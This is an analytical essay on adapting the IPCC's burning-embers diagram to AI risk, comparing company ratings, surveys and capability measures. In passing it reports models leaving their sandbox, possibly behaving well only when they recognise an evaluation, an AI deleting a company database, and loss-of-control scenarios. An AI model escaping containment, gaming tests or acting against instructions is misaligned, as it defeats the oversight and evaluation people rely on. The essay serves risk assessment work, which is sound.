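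The sandbox results show that the risk rating depends little on any single measure. Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, yet it received a worse rating than Mythos 5 did in June. The ratings are consistent if the general doubts that arose in August outweigh the better sandbox result, and if a more capable model could also do more harm when it misbehaves. Anthropic has not published a formula for weighing these factors.

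Each word also covers a range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so the risk grew but the label stayed the same. Risk also rises within the purple part of an embers column without a change of colour. The words are also easy to mix up. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which had "low" where the detailed section had "very low".

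Anthropic's own staff decide the rating, and the August report includes Claude's review of their assessment. The company has also asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for outside reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the reviewers received an unredacted report and other materials. They found the evidence generally clear but identified some places where more analysis would help.

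The October review of the August report was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could test the report's reasoning more easily than the facts it relied on. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

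Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is "low". He called Anthropic's decisions about small changes in risk "a function of vibes", meaning that staff collect a lot of data and then go by their overall impression, although he thinks most of the decisions are good. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Mowshowitz's main objection was that the company should therefore have concluded that Mythos 5.2 had crossed its threshold for automating that work. Anthropic had revised this threshold and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in August, which makes it harder to compare decisions made before and after.

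Other outsiders examine how well the documents support this kind of checking. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, and does not evaluate the models.

On the whole, Anthropic's rating is easier to trace than the colours in the IPCC's 2001 diagram. Anthropic has published its claims, evidence and a list of limitations, so a critic can say which step in the argument looks weak. But the final judgement, which reduces the argument to a one-word rating, is as hard to check as the IPCC's decision to colour a column red.

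### Surveys that give probabilities

Expert surveys provide numerical estimates of risk, whereas companies mostly describe it in words. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The institute asked them about human-caused pandemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people.

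| Situation | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Without the AI capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same capability, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

A constant yearly risk of 0.3% would mean about a 3% chance over ten years, and 1.5% would mean about 14%. The experts' median forecast was that AI would not reach this level until after 2030, but tests showed that a model had reached it by April 2025. This suggests that experts may judge the effects of a capability better than its timing, or that they misjudge both.

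This table resembles an embers column more than any other format in use does. It shows risk at stated levels of capability, with and without safeguards, but it has only two capability levels and covers a single risk.

Broader questions produce a much wider range of answers. The largest survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 participants. They gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power by humanity. A different group of participants, asked only about the case in which humans lose control of AI, gave a median of 10%, although that case is part of the first one and can't be more probable. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of participants gave a probability of at least 10%.

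Some of that difference may be chance, since different people answered the two questions. But it suggests that many participants had no firm number and that the wording helped produce their answers. Unlike the embers diagram, the survey shows how much the researchers disagree. It can't show why they disagree, because a researcher can answer 5% without relying on any particular study.

In work published in December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, divided cyberattacks into steps and used expert estimates to judge how much AI would increase the number of attackers, their chance of success and the resulting damage. A critic can challenge one of these estimates without rejecting the whole result. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects and classifies more than 1,600 risks from published frameworks, but inclusion does not indicate how serious a risk is.

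### Degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

They based the scale on scenarios in the literature. From the 130 works they reviewed, they drew 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction. About half the estimates came from existing studies, and the researchers made rough calculations for the rest.

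The graph plots the severity of each scenario against its persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. Both axes run from 0 to 100, and a loss in dollars becomes a position through a logarithm:

position = 100 × log₁₀(loss) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

| Loss | Position |
|---|---|
| $1.4 billion, the lower boundary of bounded loss of control | 62 |
| $30 billion, the least costly scenario | 71 |
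| $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| $550 trillion, the top of the scale | 100 |

A disaster that costs a hundredth as much as the worst case scores only 14 points lower. Even the least costly of the 12 scenarios lies above the lower boundary, so none is classed as a "deviation", even though that is the only degree with examples from everyday use, such as the deleted database.

The researchers also used the same dollar estimate for both axes, because little has been published about persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. The researchers acknowledge this, describe the boundaries as inexact and invite others to improve the method. They explicitly give no probabilities, so the graph can show policymakers how bad an outcome would be, but not whether today's models make it more likely.

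*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing booklet by the Federation of American Scientists for a joint project with the Future of Life Institute, has no graded scale of risk. It divides risk into threat (who might act and why), vulnerability (where systems could fail) and consequence (what follows if they do). It recommends stricter rules for the most capable tier of systems but doesn't define the tiers.

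Readers with different views of AI may grade the same evidence differently. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will consider the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks overrated. A reader who sees AI as a powerful but normal technology will expect defences to catch up over a couple of decades, while one who expects superintelligence will want far-reaching rules soon. The booklet lists questions for policymakers to ask anyone who proposes a policy, including what evidence would change that person's mind. A good answer would partly serve the purpose of a written test for a risk level.

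### What the formats lack and what they do better

An embers diagram shows how a risk grows along one scale, including at levels the world has not reached. Anthropic's rating describes models that already exist, so a government can't learn from it how much the risk would grow with a model twice as capable. Company tiers also cover capabilities that models have not reached, but only one or two thresholds ahead. The pandemic survey shows the risk at a future level of capability, but AI had already reached that level by the time the survey was published.

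The AI formats also have no shared scale. IPCC authors start from the same four definitions, but OpenAI's "High", Anthropic's "low" and Shanghai's yellow are defined differently and can't go side by side in one figure. Most of these formats lack a separate confidence level, so a change in danger and a change in certainty can look the same. No intergovernmental body has approved any of the ratings, which come largely from companies with a commercial interest in releasing their models.

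In other respects, policymakers get more from the AI formats than from an embers diagram. Anthropic revised its rating within weeks of disclosing the incidents, whereas IPCC assessments are several years apart. A tier specifies which safeguards a company should add, and a colour zone can mean that it should stop. The surveys report probabilities and show the disagreement between experts. A critic can also accept seven of the claims in the August report's chain and reject the eighth, which nobody could do with the yellow and red of the 2001 embers diagram.

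## Whether an embers diagram could be drawn for AI

Nobody appears to have published an embers diagram for AI risk or a proposal to draw one. The closest figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 risks. MIT's *Delphi findings* website shows the answers in a heat map with a row for each risk. The strength of the colour shows what share of the experts expected each level of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The website also compares ratings with and without measures to reduce the risk. The heat map shows how far the experts disagreed, which an embers diagram doesn't. But it has no axis for capability, so it doesn't show how the risks would change as AI systems improve.

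An embers diagram for AI would need a capability measure in place of temperature, a set of risks, a test for each risk level, and experts to place the transitions between levels. The capability measure is probably the hardest part.

### What temperature offers as an axis

The world has only one global temperature at a time, and research groups in many countries measure it independently, in units that stay the same. Warming also causes the harms the IPCC's diagrams cover, through changes in heat, rainfall and sea level, so researchers can usually relate a study of crop losses or coral to an amount of warming.

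AI has no such single value. Anthropic scores models on its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. In November 2026 the company's best released model scored 179.4, while a model that only its staff could use scored 186.3. These scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published in December. The best model that anyone can download would have a different score.

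The score that matters depends on the risk. An amateur seeking help with a weapon can use only available models, but a model could escape its developer's control before release. A line marked "today" would therefore be at different heights in different columns, whereas a line for today's warming is level across a climate diagram.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like temperature, it can be measured in fixed units, and engineers can calculate it before training starts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models.

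The compute used in a single training run no longer indicates how capable the model is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reports. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above that figure. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments.

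Suppose algorithms become five times more efficient each year (an invented rate). If a risk becomes high at 10²⁶ operations this year, models with the same ability will need only 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after. The authors would have to move every transition each year even if their view of the danger had not changed. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵, which would cover more models but become outdated in the same way.

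Compute is more like emissions than like temperature, because people can limit it and it contributes to the outcome they worry about. Climate scientists can relate emissions to warming with a known range of uncertainty, but the relation between compute and capability changes whenever algorithms improve.

### Pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that companies instead compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies could agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass a limit until they were better able to understand and monitor what their models do.

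Loss covers only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, models practise tasks such as coding and get rewards for good results, and this can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 reports it, shows how large the effect is:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
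| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

On an axis of loss, GPT-4.5 would appear more dangerous than o3, although o3 is more capable. A limit set at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

The relation between loss and ability also changes over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Growth in scores on the combined index did not speed up nearly as much.

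Outsiders also cannot compare the numbers between companies, because OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code and Anthropic uses different data. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the result depends on how a company splits text into units for its models. He still finds the measure useful, mainly for tracking one family of models over time.

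### A combined benchmark index

An index of final performance avoids the problem with reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The method comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). It uses item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a value for ability and each benchmark a value for difficulty, and the method estimates both from the results. In its simplest form:

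expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

hugobowne's guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. Researchers can also add harder benchmarks when the old ones become too easy.

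The scale is a convention, however. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's index and 169.9 on Anthropic's version, which includes some internal tests. If experts placed a transition at 165 without saying which index they meant, the model would be below it on Epoch AI's index but above it on Anthropic's. Anthropic also tests its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one, so even scores on the same index are not strictly comparable.

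Revisions cause a similar problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changed the mix of benchmarks in a different index in September 2026. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports that almost every score fell by about six points. The IPCC had a much milder version of this problem when estimates of past warming were revised. Anyone drawing an AI diagram would have to keep using one fixed version of an index, or recalculate all the transitions whenever the index changed.

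A general index is also a poor measure of particular dangers, because two models can have the same overall score when only one is good at biology. A single temperature-like number will therefore fit some columns badly. The IPCC gave three risks their own axes in 2014, and an AI panel could do the same. For loss of control, the axis might be the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures for this share inside the company.

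If governments attach rules to the diagram, the index would be harder to manipulate than pretraining loss. Kaplan argues that a company that wants to stay below a limit can make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on an index of final abilities, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

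### Task length and calendar time

The length of task a model can complete is easier for a policymaker to understand than an index score. METR's version, called the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. But *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, describes METR's original benchmark as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models complete so many of its tasks that it can no longer measure them well. An embers diagram needs precision at this upper end of the scale, where the colours would still be changing. The length of task a model can complete also depends on the type of task, so a model that can do programming that would take a person a week may not be good at changing voters' minds.

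A column plotted against years would be easy to understand, and ministers often want to know when to expect a risk. But it would combine a judgment about how dangerous a given capability is with a judgment about when that capability will arrive. If the colours later turned out to be in the wrong place, readers could not tell which judgment was wrong.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that the rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, but for Anthropic's only in late 2025. Extending the earlier trend would have placed every later transition too late.

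The date depends heavily on the pace of progress. Between June and November 2026, the score of Anthropic's best released model rose from 169.9 to 179.4, or about 1.9 points a month. Suppose a risk becomes high at 190, a value invented for this example. Anthropic's released models would reach 190 in about April 2027 at the same pace, and in about October at half the pace. The company's best internal model scores 186.3, so its internal models could reach 190 by January 2027 at the same pace.

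An AI version could show time and danger separately by using the two-panel layout of the IPCC's 2001 figure. The left panel would plot index scores over time, with separate lines for internal, released and downloadable models, and the right panel would hold the burning-embers columns. A fixed version of a combined index seems the least bad candidate for the shared axis.

### Five possible columns

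The choice of risks is less technical but just as open to dispute. In the Delphi study, each expert picked the three areas that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Concentration of power was next at 23.5%, then disinformation at 22.1%.

The answer also depends on how the question is asked. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th out of 24 risks as a top concern but only 20th for severity. All the experts could choose any risk as a top concern, but they rated severity only in areas they knew. A panel would find it hard to defend choosing its columns from only one of these lists.

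The table sketches five columns with invented tests for each risk level. Below the moderate level, a column would be white.

| Column | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Investigators trace damaging attacks to help from AI | AI-assisted attacks repeatedly interrupt hospitals, power or payments | Attacks outpace repairs for months |
| Biological weapons | In controlled trials, AI makes novices clearly better at relevant laboratory work | Novices with AI do as well as trained specialists | AI also defeats the main existing defences |
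| Disinformation | Field studies show that AI campaigns changed people's beliefs or votes | Such campaigns decide national elections | Voters and courts can no longer tell real evidence from fake |
| Concentration of power | Leaders use AI for tasks that their staff had refused to do | Several governments or companies escape legal checks in this way | Elections and courts can no longer remove them |
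| Loss of control | AI acts against instructions and causes harm that people easily contain | The damage exceeds $1.4 billion and is difficult to contain | People have no clear way to regain control |

The tests for loss of control roughly follow Stix and colleagues' three degrees. Cases like the deleted company database already meet the test for moderate risk, so this column is yellow at today's level of capability.

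For cyberattacks, the panel could also use work on "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger stronger safeguards. Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists the ability to "dramatically uplift" the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources, and the ability to greatly speed up the discovery of new software flaws. Two panels could apply words like "dramatically" consistently only if the words were tied to numbers, as in the IPCC's 2019 land report.

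### What could replace detection and attribution

Since 2014, a column in the IPCC's diagrams has turned yellow only when scientists can detect an impact and attribute it to climate change. For AI, detection would mean finding that something harmful has become more common or easier to do, and attribution would mean showing that AI contributed.

Controlled trials can provide part of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of novices complete a laboratory task without AI and 35% complete it with AI. The share of the second group's successes that depended on AI is:

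1 − (20 / 35) = 43%

Climate scientists use the same ratio to estimate how much of the risk of a heatwave is due to warming. The trial is better evidence in one way, because researchers can assign people to the two groups at random, whereas climate scientists can't observe an Earth without emissions for comparison. But a laboratory task is only one step towards an attack, and people who complete it may fail at other steps.

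Records of real incidents would show actual harm, if companies reported the incidents. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested having institutions collect incident reports and data on how people use AI models, and use both to decide when to revise a risk assessment. They gave the example of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators.

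If every column required proof of harm, the biological weapons column would stay white until after an attack. An AI panel could relax this rule for rare catastrophes, as the IPCC did for sea level, and accept trial results in place of proof of harm. It could add a pattern to colours based on trials so that readers could distinguish them from colours based on actual harm.

There is a more basic difference from climate. In an embers diagram, colours never get paler as warming increases, but some AI risks might fall as models improve. Kaplan reports the results of automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models from the same period, in which a lower score is better:

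| Model, from least to most capable | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The most capable model behaved best. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Better average behaviour also doesn't necessarily mean less risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. But the experts would still have to consider whether a column might go from red back to yellow, a question that IPCC authors haven't faced.

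### Paired columns for safeguards and access

The IPCC draws some risks twice, once assuming low adaptation and once assuming high adaptation. For AI misuse, the equivalent would be one column for models with working safeguards and another for models without them. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards, would be at the same height on the axis but could have different colours.

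In the Forecasting Research Institute's pandemic survey, experts' median estimates of the yearly risk were 0.3% without the AI capability, 1.5% with it, and 0.4% with both the capability and safeguards. By these estimates, safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk: (1.5 − 0.4) / (1.5 − 0.3) = 92%.

People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. A downloadable model therefore belongs in the column without safeguards, whatever protections it had at release.

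For loss of control, the useful comparison is what the model can do, rather than who can use it. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at the setting in which people use an AI system, the resources it can reach, and the actions it has permission to take. One column could assume an agent that has narrow permissions and needs a person to approve its important actions. The other could assume an agent that can spend money, change software and start other agents without approval.

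An AI column showing risk with safeguards in place should be based on safeguards that companies have tested. If it assumed perfect safeguards, like the "maximum potential response" in the IPCC's 2019 oceans report, it would make a company look safer than it is.

### Six experts in two camps

IPCC authors combine a group's judgments into one transition. This works reasonably well when the experts' answers cluster around a central value, but AI experts' views may be too far apart for a central value to represent them.

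In an invented example, six experts judge where on Anthropic's version of the index the risk of cyberattacks goes from moderate to high. Three answer 150 because they think attackers benefit first, since a defender has to repair every system and an attacker needs only one flaw. The other three answer 190 because they expect defenders to use the same models to find and fix most flaws before anyone exploits them.

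The mean is (3 × 150 + 3 × 190) / 6 = 170, a value that nobody holds. The median is also 170. If the authors draw the transition as a blur from 150 to 190, the column shows the following for actual models:

| Model and actual score | Blurred column | Experts who answered 150 | Experts who answered 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (149) | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Fable 5 (169.9) | 50% of the way to high | High | Moderate |
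| Fable 5.2 (179.4) | 74% of the way to high | High | Moderate |
| Anthropic's best internal model (186.3) | 91% of the way to high | High | Moderate |

Three of the six experts think the risk became high some time ago, and the other three think it is still moderate. But a minister who looks at the blurred column will conclude that the risk has been rising steadily and that Fable 5.2 is most of the way to high, which none of the experts believes.

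The blur would look the same if the six had answered 150, 158, 166, 174, 182 and 190. The mean and range are identical, but 170 would then be a fair summary of the group's opinion. Readers can't tell from a blurred column which group produced it.

The diagram could show both camps by splitting the column lengthwise. The left half would turn red at 150 and the right half at 190, with a short note on why the experts disagree. A minister would then see that the decision depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, and could ask for evidence about that, such as how quickly organisations repair discovered flaws. If repairs became much slower than attacks, some of the experts who answered 190 might change their minds.

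One argument against dividing columns is that a government could pick the half it likes. Another is that five columns, two levels of safeguards and two camps would give readers 20 strips to compare. A third is that with only six people, a camp might exist only because of who was invited.

To limit the number of divided columns, the authors could ask each expert for a range as well as a best estimate, as in the 2019 land report. They would then divide a column only when the group's combined value falls outside every expert's range. If the experts in the example had all given ranges of 15 points either side of their answers, 170 would fall outside all six ranges, and the authors would divide the column. With the evenly spread answers and the same ranges, 170 would fall inside four of the six, and a blur would be enough.

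The case for showing camps of expert opinion is stronger for AI than for climate because so much of the concern about AI is about extreme outcomes. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) warns that IPCC reports tend to emphasise expected outcomes, on which authors can agree, and that this can leave out or play down more extreme possibilities. If one expert in six thinks a catastrophe is likely and the group must reach consensus, the figure may omit that expert's opinion.

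Confidence levels need more detail too, since a low one can mean poor evidence or disagreement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a figure for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The figure would separately show the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical confidence level. An embers diagram could show the first three as small symbols beside each transition. A numerical level would be harder to justify when the experts don't agree on what they are estimating.

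### Whether the evidence is good enough

The risk from AI depends more on how people use it than on how capable it is. The same model can be harmless as a writing assistant and dangerous with control of a power grid. Critics could object to the diagram on these grounds, but climate risk also depends on exposure and vulnerability, as Zommers and colleagues note, and the IPCC still drew its columns. Paired columns could show some of the effect of use, though two or three settings can't cover the thousands of ways people use AI. The diagram would be more useful for setting general limits than for making decisions about a particular product.

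Forecasting is a more serious problem. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public, but they also underestimated it. A capability axis reduces the damage from such errors, because an expert can say that risk becomes high at 190 without predicting when models will reach 190.

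But the experts must still predict what people will do with a capability that doesn't exist yet, and nobody has scored those predictions in the same way. The upper part of each column would therefore deserve low confidence. IPCC authors have the same difficulty with high levels of warming, but they can use physical models of a 4°C world, while AI researchers have no comparable model of an AI system that scores 220.

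The evidence is weaker still when models suspect they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Kaplan gives a similar caveat about the misalignment scores, noting that Fable 5.2, which behaved best, also showed the most awareness of being tested. It may have behaved well because it is better aligned or because it recognised the test.

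This affects some columns more than others. A trial with novices measures what people achieve with the model's help, so a model that detects the trial can distort the result only by helping less than it could. A test of whether a model will disobey its users is much easier to distort, since the model only has to obey them when it detects a test. For the loss-of-control column, the experts should therefore rely more on incidents in ordinary use and give the transitions a lower confidence level until researchers find tests that models can't detect.

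### Speed and access to data

The IPCC has produced six main assessments in 37 years. On Epoch AI's index, the top score rose by 12.5 points in ten months, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A diagram that took five years to prepare would therefore describe models that nobody used any more.

An AI diagram would not need to follow the IPCC's timetable. A standing panel could keep its protocol and definitions fixed and update one column at a time. It could meet whenever the best released model had gained, say, ten points since the last update, and after any serious incident. Two rounds of private answers and a discussion could take weeks rather than years if the experts already had the evidence. But frequent updates could leave less time for review, which is part of what makes the IPCC's judgments credible.

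Much of that evidence belongs to companies, which may not let outsiders publish it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers had extensive access and could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing.

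An embers diagram based on such evidence would have the same fault as the 2001 version, because readers could see the colour but not the reasons for it. Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. These evaluators could take part in the elicitation or check the evidence that others use. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but the companies don't employ them. Even then, a panel would know less about companies that refuse access, and it should leave their models off the diagram or mark them as unassessed, so that readers don't take missing evidence as a sign of low risk.

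### Who could publish it

The International AI Safety Report is the most practical place for a first version. It already reviews the evidence on most of the risks in the five columns, and governments can't remove a figure from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. A column with separate marks for risk and confidence would show that dilemma more clearly than several pages of text.

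The UN's scientific panel on AI has more members from outside the countries where the main companies are based, and its findings might have more influence there. It publishes summaries once a year, so it could update a column or two of the diagram each time. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* argues for a different host, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which could recruit many technical experts. But many of those experts work for AI companies, and few specialise in disease outbreaks or elections. A company could publish a diagram for its own models most quickly, but it would also have the strongest reason to understate their risks.

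Government approval would make the figure harder to disown, and it gives the IPCC's diagrams much of their authority. But the drawbacks could be greater for AI than for climate. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling noted that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They expected an AI body to face the same pressure, because AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the dangers. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and under a consensus rule either country could keep the diagram out of a report, as happened to the IPCC's updated diagram in 2007.

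As a compromise, governments could agree in advance which risks the diagram covers, what counts as moderate, high or very high risk, and which safeguards the paired columns assume. Experts would then place the colour transitions, and governments could publish comments but not change the result. Elected governments have a better claim than a panel of scientists to decide how much harm is too much, because that is a question of values. The experts would judge where a given model falls on that scale, which is mostly a question of evidence.

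Governments could still try to block the diagram by refusing to agree on definitions. But they would have to do so before they knew which colours their own companies' models would get, so it would be harder to choose definitions that favour them. A research group could first have two separate panels try the procedure on a single column. If one panel placed high risk for cyberattacks at 150 and the other at 190, it would be too early to ask any government to approve a diagram.
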